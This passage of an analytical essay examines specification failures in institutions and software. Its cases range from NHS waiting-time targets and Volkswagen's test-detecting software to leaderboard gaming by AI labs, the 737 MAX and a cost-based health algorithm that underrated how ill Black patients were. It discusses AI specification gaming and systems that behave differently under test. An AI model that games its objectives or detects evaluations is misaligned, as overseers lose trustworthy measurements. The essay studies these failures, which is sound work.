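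Changing a recorded response time from eight and a half minutes to under eight is fraud. It falsifies the measurement without getting an ambulance there any sooner, and an auditor with independent records can catch it. The eye hospital met its target without falsifying anything. It saw new patients sooner by taking time from patients whose appointments didn't count towards the target, much as the worker in the two-task model shifts effort to the measured task. An auditor who checked every waiting time there would have found nothing wrong. This is honest over-optimisation, and it is about as clear a specification failure as the research on institutions offers, because the hospital met a written target and how it did so caused patients to go blind.

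It is unclear how common such cases were, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Bevan and Hood had to rely on inquiries into particular places, which found gaming in 7% to 33% of the organisations examined. They concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine. They also compare the official figures for 2004/05, in which 96% of emergency patients got through within four hours, with a patient survey in which only 77% reported this. The gap casts doubt on the official figures, but the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients' own accounts had improved too.

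#### The comparison with Scotland

A comparison group gives stronger evidence, and Scotland provides one because it took charge of its own health service in 1999 and did not adopt the English regime. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared the two countries from 1997 to early 2004 in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*. They subtracted the change in Scotland's waiting times from the change in England's over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, but it assumes that without the targets, England's waiting times would have changed as Scotland's did.

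They found that the share of people on waiting lists who had waited more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland. The lower figure is a fall of about 20% from the 1997 level. For waits of more than a year, the fall was about 60%.

The range comes from using three sets of data, and the choice matters because managers had a reason to manipulate the published figures. Scotland's published figures were flattering too, because they left out patients who had turned down a date or whose condition counted as low priority. These patients made up 28% of the Scottish list in December 2002, and Scotland would have missed its own twelve-month target if it had included them. The hospitals' discharge records are therefore the most useful of the three sets, since neither government used them to judge performance on waiting times. They show a relative fall of 6.6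 points, so the improvement did not appear only in the published lists.

The year-by-year figures are a reason for some caution. In the discharge records, most of the gap that had opened by 2001 came from a rise in Scotland, where the share waiting over six months had gone up by about 4 points since 1997, while England's had fallen by about 2. The method depends on the assumption that England would also have got worse without targets. The case is stronger by 2003, when England's share had fallen by nearly 9 points and Scotland's was still slightly above its 1997 level. England also hired more staff, and adjusting for staffing reduces one of the estimates from 6.1 points to 3.7, which is still statistically significant.

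Propper and colleagues could not separate the effect of the targets from that of the threat of dismissal that came with them, and their data could not show side effects. A follow-up study looked for side effects and found that quality of care had not suffered, judging by measures such as death rates, according to a seminar summary from the Office of Health Economics (OHE, 2016). That is reassuring about deaths, but death rates would not have reflected what happened to the 25 eye patients.

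Even discharge records can understate waits, because they start counting when a doctor decides to admit the patient, and a hospital can delay that decision. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues of English patients between 2006 and 2009. Official waits fell drastically in those years, but total waiting time did not, because patients with shorter official waits spent longer having tests before they joined the list. Propper and colleagues studied an earlier period, so this finding does not refute theirs, but it does mean that a shorter official wait is weaker evidence of quicker treatment than it appears.

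The English targets probably did what they were meant to do, at least at first, and also caused a lot of gaming and some serious harm. Propper and colleagues valued the shorter waits at about £58 million a year, or 0.1% of the NHS budget. No one has a matching figure for the harm. Quoting only the eye hospital leaves out the benefit, and quoting only the waiting lists leaves out the harm. The result also fits Neth's point that a crude target can improve a badly run office, since English patients in 1997 could wait up to 18 months for an operation.

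### Did the American readmission penalties kill patients?

A patient who returns to hospital soon after leaving may have had poor care the first time. Since October 2012 the US government has fined hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days, starting with those treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The fines total about $500 million a year. In Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, the economist Atul Gupta calculates that one extra readmission can cost a hospital five or six times what it earns from an average stay. A hospital can avoid that cost by looking after patients better, or by being slow to readmit people who need hospital care.

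*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) examined 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. After the penalties began, deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital rose faster than before, by an extra 0.25 percentage points for heart failure patients and 0.40 for pneumonia patients. They did not rise for heart attack patients. Most of the increase was among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning sick people away.

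Deaths after discharge might also rise if hospitals had improved. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 10 die in hospital and 9 of the 90 who go home die within a month. Better care then saves two of the 10, but they are frail, and one dies within a month of going home. Deaths after discharge have risen from 10% to nearly 11%, while total deaths have fallen from 19 to 18. Gupta raises this possibility, and it is the reason to count deaths from the day of admission. When Wadhera and colleagues did so, over 45 days, the penalties were not associated with a significant increase in deaths for any of the three conditions. They wrote that further research was needed to establish whether the policy had caused the rise in deaths after discharge.

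*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) examined about 9.2 million stays from 2006 to 2014, in much the same population, and reached the opposite conclusion. It found no increase in deaths in hospital or afterwards, according to Medical Xpress' *No increase in in-hospital, post-discharge death with HRRP* (2018). Healthcare Dive reports that in-hospital death rates fell over those years from 4.3% to 3.5% for heart failure patients and from 5.3% to 4% for pneumonia patients. A third analysis, *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, projected earlier trends forward and found more heart failure deaths than expected among white patients, no clear excess among Black patients, and no excess from pneumonia in either group.

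All three studies compare later years with earlier ones, so anything else that changed in those years could affect their results. For example, if healthier patients left the traditional Medicare programme for private plans, those who remained would be sicker on average. Gupta instead compared hospitals with more reason to expect a fine to hospitals with less, and he predicted each hospital's risk of a fine from 2006 and 2007 data so that one unlucky year would not distort it. He found a 30-day death rate about 0.45 percentage points lower for heart attacks and no meaningful change for the other two conditions. The published version, *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta 2021), attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties and about half to better care.

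Gupta was defending his own paper when he explained why the studies disagree, but his study seems better designed to measure the penalties' effects. It still depends on the assumption that hospitals' underlying quality was stable over time. The claim that the programme killed thousands of people is much weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. Readmissions fell, and nobody has shown that patients' health suffered, so this case does not yet qualify as a specification failure.

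### Sales quotas, diesel engines and a leaderboard

Evidence about firms usually comes from regulators, who investigate because something has gone wrong. They can force a company to hand over documents, but they rarely have a comparison group.

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, set its branch staff quotas for selling extra products to existing customers. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank to pay a $100 million penalty because staff had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank inferred from patterns of use that about 1.5 million deposit accounts may have been unauthorised. Some 85,000 of them incurred fees totalling about $2 million, or roughly $1.30 per suspect account. The bank wanted customers who would use more of its services, but it paid for accounts that were almost worthless to it. Every branch worked under the same sales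 culture, so we can't tell from the order how many bad accounts a milder quota would have produced.

Volkswagen's case is simpler fraud. The US Environmental Protection Agency limits cars' nitrogen oxide emissions and checks compliance in a laboratory. According to the agency's notice of violation of September 2015, Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The emission controls ran fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The software worked as its programmers intended, and the company's plan worked for years. The failure was in the regulator's specification, which used a laboratory test as a proxy for clean air. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

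Public leaderboards give AI developers a target too. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

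Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions can inflate a ranking even if no one cheats. If 27 versions are equally good and each score is off by some random amount, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, as when an employer hires the luckiest test-takers. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead may be real, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. But Meta had also tuned its high-ranking model for conversation and released a different one to the public, which ranked far lower when the site tested it.

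If Meta wanted publicity on launch day, the ranking served that aim for a few days, but it misled people who used the leaderboard to choose a model.

### Cobras, nails and targets that worked

Most people learn about this subject through more entertaining stories than these. In one, British officials in Delhi pay a bounty for dead cobras, so residents breed cobras, then release them when the bounty ends. The German economist Horst Siebert named a book after the story in 2001, but people who retell it rarely cite any record from the time. In another, a Soviet factory whose target is set in tonnes makes one gigantic nail. This story seems to come from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which is decent evidence that Soviet readers recognised the problem, but not that any factory made such a nail.

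Better-documented Soviet examples are less dramatic. Bevan and Hood cite studies of factories that neglected quality because the plan counted quantity. Planners also based the next year's target on the current year's output, so managers learned to hold output back. In the words of a 1958 study, a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

The rat farms of colonial Hanoi are better documented. The historian Michael Vann described the 1902 campaign in a 2003 article based on French colonial archives. The story shows that residents gamed the bounty, but it can't show that Hanoi ended up with more rats, because the officials' count of tails doesn't reveal how many rats were alive before and after.

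Published examples of gaming are a biased sample, and folklore is the extreme case. Targets that work rarely get written about, and journalists, inspectors and academics look where they suspect trouble. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how often targets fail by counting published examples. Jacob and Levitt's Chicago study is more informative because it covered every class for which they had usable data. Most of those classes showed no sign of cheating.

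The evidence can also understate the problem. Skilled gaming leaves little trace, as the simulated cheating in Chicago demonstrated, and the people in charge may prefer not to look. Bevan and Hood suspected this of the English government, which never set up a proper audit of figures that made it look successful. Comparison groups are also scarce. Propper and colleagues point out that British governments tend to introduce a policy everywhere at once, so a robust test was not possible until Scotland took charge of its own health service. Nobody currently knows what share of targets do more harm than good.

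### What staff can show about machines

These studies show that specification failure doesn't require a very powerful optimiser. A distant threat to a school was enough to cause it, and so was a rating out of three stars. The Chicago evidence also gives some support to the idea that people under more pressure exploit more of the gap between objective and aim, because cheating rose in the classes with the most to fear and hardly at all elsewhere.

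But most of these cases, like the call centre, involve people who understood the aim and put something else first. Chicago's teachers knew that the test was meant to measure learning, and Volkswagen's engineers knew what the emissions limit was for, or they would not have needed to detect the test. A trained model may lack that understanding, so the remedies could differ. A hospital manager fears dismissal, for example, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a program.

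People also refrain from gaming targets for reasons of their own. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital, St George's, that twice reported its own bad results in heart and lung transplants and suspended the operations before the government stepped in. They call people who do this "saints", and those who don't volunteer their failures but don't fiddle the figures either "honest triers". A target is much safer in an institution with plenty of both. Bevan and Hood worried that targets erode this restraint, because honest staff see others gain by gaming. How much of this restraint a trained model has depends on its training, and we can't measure it by studying teachers or hospital managers.

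The eye hospital and leaderboard cases apply more easily to machines because neither requires an intent to cheat. The remedy that worked best also applies to machines. Investigators used the supervised retest, the discharge records and the emissions measured on the road as second measurements that nobody had been optimising. Such a measurement only works while it is not part of the target. If Chicago had announced that it would judge schools by the retest, teachers would have had a reason to cheat on that too.

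## Accident investigations and incident databases

An airliner crash cannot be hidden the way a long hospital wait can, so accident investigators start from a harm that everyone accepts and work back to its cause. They often have legal power to read the code, the design documents and the staff's emails, which makes them well placed to tell whether a system malfunctioned or did harm by following its specification.

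### Leveson's thesis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has worked on software safety for about 40 years, believes that software involved in accidents has nearly always done what its designers asked. In *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, she wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Requirements are the written statements of what software must do. She had seen hundreds of software-related accidents and knew of none in which programmers received correct, complete and safe requirements but implemented them wrongly. Testing the software against its requirements would not have prevented such accidents, because the software would have passed.

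Leveson's examples in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* include the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software was meant to stop the engines when a sensor in one of the legs detected the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors also gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, but the requirements did not mention it. Most likely, the software took the false signal for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres up, and the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996, after its main and backup guidance computers received the same unexpected number and shut themselves down, as their designers intended. The number came from a function that engineers had carried over from Ariane 4, though the new rocket did not need it.

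Other accidents in the same paper fit Leveson's thesis less well. In 1999 a military satellite ended up in a useless orbit because an engineer mistakenly entered a wrong constant in a data file, though better checks would have caught the slip. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program supplied thruster data in English units instead of metric ones. Accounts differ on whether anyone had specified the units. The developers said that the specification did require metric units. If so, the code departed from a correct requirement. Leveson's thesis is also hard to refute, because after almost any accident someone can name a requirement that would have prevented it and say the original requirements were incomplete.

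For harder data, Leveson cites Robyn Lutz, who studied 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. According to a 2017 summary of Lutz's paper, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, 209 of the errors were safety-related. In about half of these, the software did not follow its functional requirements, which seems to contradict Leveson. But Lutz traced most of them to people who had misunderstood what the software needed to do, and missing requirements played a part in nearly half of those misunderstandings. Engineers also caught these errors before they could do harm, and the errors that testing misses may differ.

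In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop and her colleagues at NASA classified 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in spacecraft and aircraft. In 40% of them, the software had no code for the situation that arose, and only about 18% were ordinary programming mistakes. This supports a weaker version of Leveson's thesis, but Prokop doubts that better requirements would have prevented all the incidents involving missing code. In 2007, for example, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line. She suggests that realistic testing was more likely to find that fault than a written requirement.

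Such percentages depend heavily on who classifies the accidents. Prokop counts the Ariane 5 failure as a programming error, while Leveson blames both the specification and the design. In 2008, false sensor readings made a Qantas Airbus pitch down, seriously injuring 12 people. Prokop attributes this to missing code and unusual sensor behaviour. A contributor to *Correctness by Construction*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, cites the flight as a near-disaster in which software did depart from its requirements.

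Even if Leveson is right, a flawed requirement is only part of the kind of specification failure that AI researchers fear. The lander's software followed an instruction that did not match its designers' aim, but it had no score to raise and did not search for anything. Where her cases involve optimisation, managers did most of it. Investigators found that the Mars teams concentrated on cost and schedule and gave too little attention to risk. On SOHO, a solar observatory that lost contact with Earth for four months in 1998, a change of management encouraged decisions that put scientific results ahead of the spacecraft's safety. Safety had become the unrewarded task in the two-task model and lost effort to the tasks that managers were tracking.

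### Four investigations

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared. According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), one large sale triggered the crash.

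A fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion (FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*). It used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began passing them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold more (CNNMoney, 2010). It finished the sale in about 20 minutes. In another large sale during the previous 12 months, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts,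 using a mix of manual and automated trading that also took price and time into account.

Volume was a proxy for how much the market could absorb. It usually works, but it failed when a few firms were trading the same contracts back and forth. The regulators' account is still disputed. The exchange replied that the sale made up less than 9% of trading while it ran. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

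Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, it added a program, MCAS, that pushed the nose down whenever a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. The program relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. The software pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. A similar crash in Ethiopia followed in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two accidents.

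During development, Boeing had increased how far the program could move the tail each time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds, but the pilots faced several other alarms at once. The software did what Boeing had designed it to do, so the MAX case strongly supports Leveson's argument.

If anything was optimising in this case, it was the company. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing managers a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. As in the call centre, staff knew what the work was for but had a financial incentive to pursue something else.

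The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found several separate faults behind the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was struck by an Uber test car in Tempe in 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software's designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

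Uber's self-driving software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had programmed this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during computer control and cut the test crew from two people to one. The delay comes closest to a specification failure, since it traded safety for fewer false alarms. But it was a fixed rule that engineers chose, and the software had already misjudged what was in front of the car.

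In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused an old switch, which on the eighth server turned on a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. An earlier code change had disabled the function's check for whether an order had been filled, so it kept trading. According to the SEC's order against the firm, the function turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

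The intended aim suffered in all four cases. The other questions for identifying a specification failure get different answers:

| Case | Written objective | Did the system achieve it? | Did pursuing it cause the harm? | Was the software searching for a higher score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Sell at 9% of recent volume | Yes | In part | No, it followed a fixed rule |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Lower the nose if the sensor shows too steep an angle | Yes | Yes | No, it followed a fixed rule |
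| Uber test car | Recognise obstacles and avoid them | No | No | Only when Uber trained it to recognise objects |
| Knight Capital | Fill customers' orders | No | No | No |

The Flash Crash and the MAX would probably have done less harm with lower settings. An algorithm limited to 3% of volume would have sold at a third of the speed, and pilots could more easily have countered a program that moved the tail by 0.6 degrees. In this respect they look like specification failures. They show that even a very simple program can do great damage by following an instruction literally. But neither program searched for better ways to meet its objective, so these cases can't show what happens when a system searches harder.

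### Collections of AI incidents

Four famous accidents can't show what is typical, and several organisations have tried to collect cases more systematically. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, takes reports from volunteers and the press. Editors group reports of one event under a single number and include alleged harms and near misses as well as proven harms. By the end of 2025, the database had more than 1,200 incidents. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new ones for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

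The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies much more on automation. Software scans news articles from around the world, groups those about the same event and classifies them. The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have, and its total is in the thousands. The difference between the two collections' totals comes largely from how each finds and groups events, so it is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

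The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read reports from the AI Incident Database and classify each case. It records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. These categories can't isolate specification failures, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian and a program that pursues a badly chosen target would both count as unintentional harm by an AI system after deployment. The tracker also sorts incidents by type of risk, with separate categories for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones and for AI that lacks capability or robustness. This comes closer to identifying specification failures, but the model still has to infer the cause from news reports, whose writers rarely know the system's objective.

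Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor, who worked on the AI Incident Database, tried in 2022 to classify its incidents by technical cause. They recorded known causes separately from those an expert considered only likely, because few public reports describe how a system works internally. An official investigation can take a year or more and fill hundreds of pages, so the people who run a database cannot investigate a thousand incidents in that depth.

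#### Systems that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, used another such collection, which journalists had helped to compile. They selected 283 of its more than 800 cases, dated 2012 to 2021, in which someone had presented the technology as AI or data-driven and its failure caused the harm. They sorted the failures by cause. Some systems were built for an impossible task, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered, met conditions after release that their developers had not prepared for, or never had the abilities their sellers claimed.

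One of their examples began when British journalists found people cheating on English tests that foreign students took for their visas. The testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It classed 97% of the 58,459 British tests as suspicious and 58% as invalid. The Home Office began to cancel visas without any expert opinion on the method. Experts later estimated the method's error rate at anywhere from 1% to 30%. Of 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions, 3,600 won.

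Raji and colleagues argue from such cases that people who fear misspecified objectives wrongly assume developers can "get AI systems to execute on any clearly declared objectives" and only have to choose the right ones. A system has to work before it can pursue the wrong objective too effectively. The researchers call worries about losing control of a highly intelligent machine extremely premature, and think these worries draw attention away from products that should never have gone on sale.

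The paper's argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because AI agents have since become capable enough to break into other organisations' computers. It also relies on a sharper line between dysfunction and misspecification than the paper's own categories provide. The paper describes predictive policing as practically impossible because accurate data on crime do not exist, so developers have to use poor proxies. Such a program might predict recorded crime very well and actual crime badly. The paper counts it as a system that does not work, but it could equally be a system that works towards the wrong target. The paper's cases can't show how often either problem occurs, because they include only technology that had failed.

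#### Hadshar's search for real cases

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) started with the argument that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and looked for evidence for each step. An existing list contained more than 70 examples of specification gaming, and she judged the evidence strong that AI systems would game their objectives to some degree.

She complained that most of the clear examples came from toy settings, such as a video game in which a boat circled to collect points and never finished the race. She found some harm from systems in use, mainly biased decisions and misinformation. She cited a healthcare program that underrated how sick Black patients were as an example of specification gaming, but found falsehoods from language models harder to classify. A model trained to predict the next word may produce falsehoods because its objective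 doesn't require truth, or because it isn't capable enough. One researcher she interviewed considered the classification a matter of judgement.

None of the examples she found in 2023 was catastrophic. She explained that a catastrophe of this type would need an unusual combination: the fault in the objective must be subtle enough for people to deploy the system where the stakes are high, and the system must then behave very differently from what they wanted. She interviewed six researchers who worked on catastrophic risk, and several said that real examples were only a small part of their reasons for concern. More examples, or a shortage of them, might therefore not change their minds much.

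Toy settings may dominate the known cases partly because outsiders can observe them more easily. In a game, the objective is a line of code, the score is on the screen and anyone can watch the boat go round in circles. Companies rarely publish the objectives of their commercial systems, so a reporter can describe the harm but may be unable to tell whether the system malfunctioned or achieved its objective. Hadshar's finding is evidence that clear public cases were rare in 2023, but it is weaker evidence that specification failures in deployed systems were rare.

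### From cases to rates

One well-investigated accident is enough to prove that something can happen. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed that software can kill hundreds of people while meeting its requirements. Working out how often something happens also requires knowing how many times people used the system, including the times when nothing went wrong, and incident databases don't record that. If two programs each appear in ten reports, but people used one a thousand times and the other ten million times, the first has ten thousand times as many reported incidents per use, yet a database shows them as equal. The 56% rise in incidents in 2024 is ambiguous for the same reason. If the use of AI doubled that year, incidents per use fell.

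The number of incidents is uncertain because an incident is recorded only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and tells a reporter or an editor. A fatal car crash is likely to make the news, while a job applicant rejected by a faulty program may never learn that a program was involved. More press interest in AI can raise the count even if harm stays constant.

Investigators can better estimate the risk of future accidents when they know how often a system will be used. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the 737 MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if its software was not fixed. The estimate drew on figures for how many aircraft would fly and how often, along with an assumption about how many crews would fail to respond correctly. Selling algorithms also run every trading day, but the regulators who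 investigated the Flash Crash found only two single-day sales by one trader in the previous year that were as large as the one under investigation, far too few to show how often such a sale would end in a crash.

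## Algorithms that rank, price and allocate

Researchers can avoid the gaps in incident databases by obtaining all of an algorithm's decisions, including those nobody complained about, and comparing them with what its owners wanted. The most complete audit of this kind examined software that helps American hospitals decide who should get extra care.

### Predicting costs instead of illness

Many American health systems run care schemes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. The schemes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the scores that one of the most widely used algorithms gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539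 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues checked this against medical records. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

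The researchers then made the same comparison with medical bills, and the gap almost disappeared. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. The algorithm's makers had trained it to predict spending, and it did so about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons, such as trouble getting to a clinic, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

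To see how many places Black patients lost because of this, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a different selection. They swapped a White patient above the cutoff for a Black patient below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and stopped when the next pair was equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A better algorithm would probably not reach 46.5%, because the swaps used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict. To see what an algorithm could achieve, the researchers trained three new ones on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each one scored highest.

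| Target in training | Share of everyone's total costs | Share of everyone's avoidable costs | Share of everyone's chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled Black patients' share of the places. The algorithm's maker repeated the original test on 3.7 million patients in its national data and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the target with an index that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

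This is a specification failure without strategic behaviour. The software could raise its score only by predicting costs correctly, so it is too strong to call this specification gaming, as Hadshar did. The evidence about the cause is better than in the studies of schools and hospitals, because here researchers could change the target and keep everything else the same.

This case differs from the usual one, in which a proxy fails when it is optimised too hard. Black patients made up only 11.9% of the records, so a lottery would have given them even fewer places than the algorithm did. Optimising the proxy less would therefore not have helped them. They lost out only compared with the places they would have received under a better target.

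Optimising harder for a biased target can make the results worse. Suppose the hospital also gave its algorithm each patient's address. People who live next door to a hospital may visit it for minor complaints, so the address would improve the predictions of cost while giving more places on the care scheme to healthier people. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies how the choice of such information affects who gets a place on this type of scheme.

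Obermeyer and colleagues measured who got priority but not what happened to the patients who missed out. Like the hospital, they assumed that the sickest patients benefit most. Doctors could have corrected the scores but made little difference. Of the patients who joined the scheme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if enrolment had depended on the scores alone, and the difference could be due to chance. Ordinary checks would probably have missed the fault too. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a conventional test of validity would have approved cost as a reliable measure and cleared the model.

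### What Facebook and Twitter rewarded

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that contact with friends and family was better for people's well-being and that he expected time on the site to fall. To measure these interactions, Facebook's engineers used a points system, which The Wall Street Journal described in 2021 from documents leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen. A like earned one point, a reaction such as the angry face earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30, so a bitter argument could earn as much as a friendly conversation.

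In internal research included in the same documents, Facebook staff reported that misinformation, abuse and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties had told the company that they were posting more negative material because it now reached more people. In 2020 Facebook cut the ranking value of the angry-face reaction to zero. According to The Washington Post, Facebook's data scientists then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and no drop in user activity.

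Facebook's staff had far better data than any outsider and little reason to make their employer look bad. But Haugen chose which documents to leak, and nobody outside the company can repeat the analyses. Facebook replied that political division had started long before its feed. The angry-face result is the most convincing because the company changed one number and watched what happened.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied Twitter from the outside. In spring 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets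 from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order.

Tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which ranks by engagement, expressed somewhat more hostility to the reader's political opponents than the most recent tweets did (by 0.24 standard deviations). Its political tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75). Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Participants said they wanted to see tweets like the algorithm's slightly more than the most recent ones overall (by 0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18).

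Milli and colleagues also reranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person had asked for. This made the feed less angry and less hostile, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. What people say they want is therefore another imperfect proxy, just as users' approval is when developers train chatbots on it and get flattery. A platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets, perhaps including civil ones from the other side, so it might do better than this simulation. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

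### Do feeds change political attitudes?

Participants in the Twitter audit felt slightly worse about the other party after reading tweets chosen by the algorithm than after reading the most recent tweets (a difference of 0.17 standard deviations). The researchers asked about each tweet as people read it, so the audit can't show whether the feeling lasted.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, looked for lasting effects of feed ranking. Working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, they replaced the ranked feeds of randomly chosen users with chronological ones for three months during the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different posts, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. The news site Axios reported this under a broader headline, *New research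 suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023).

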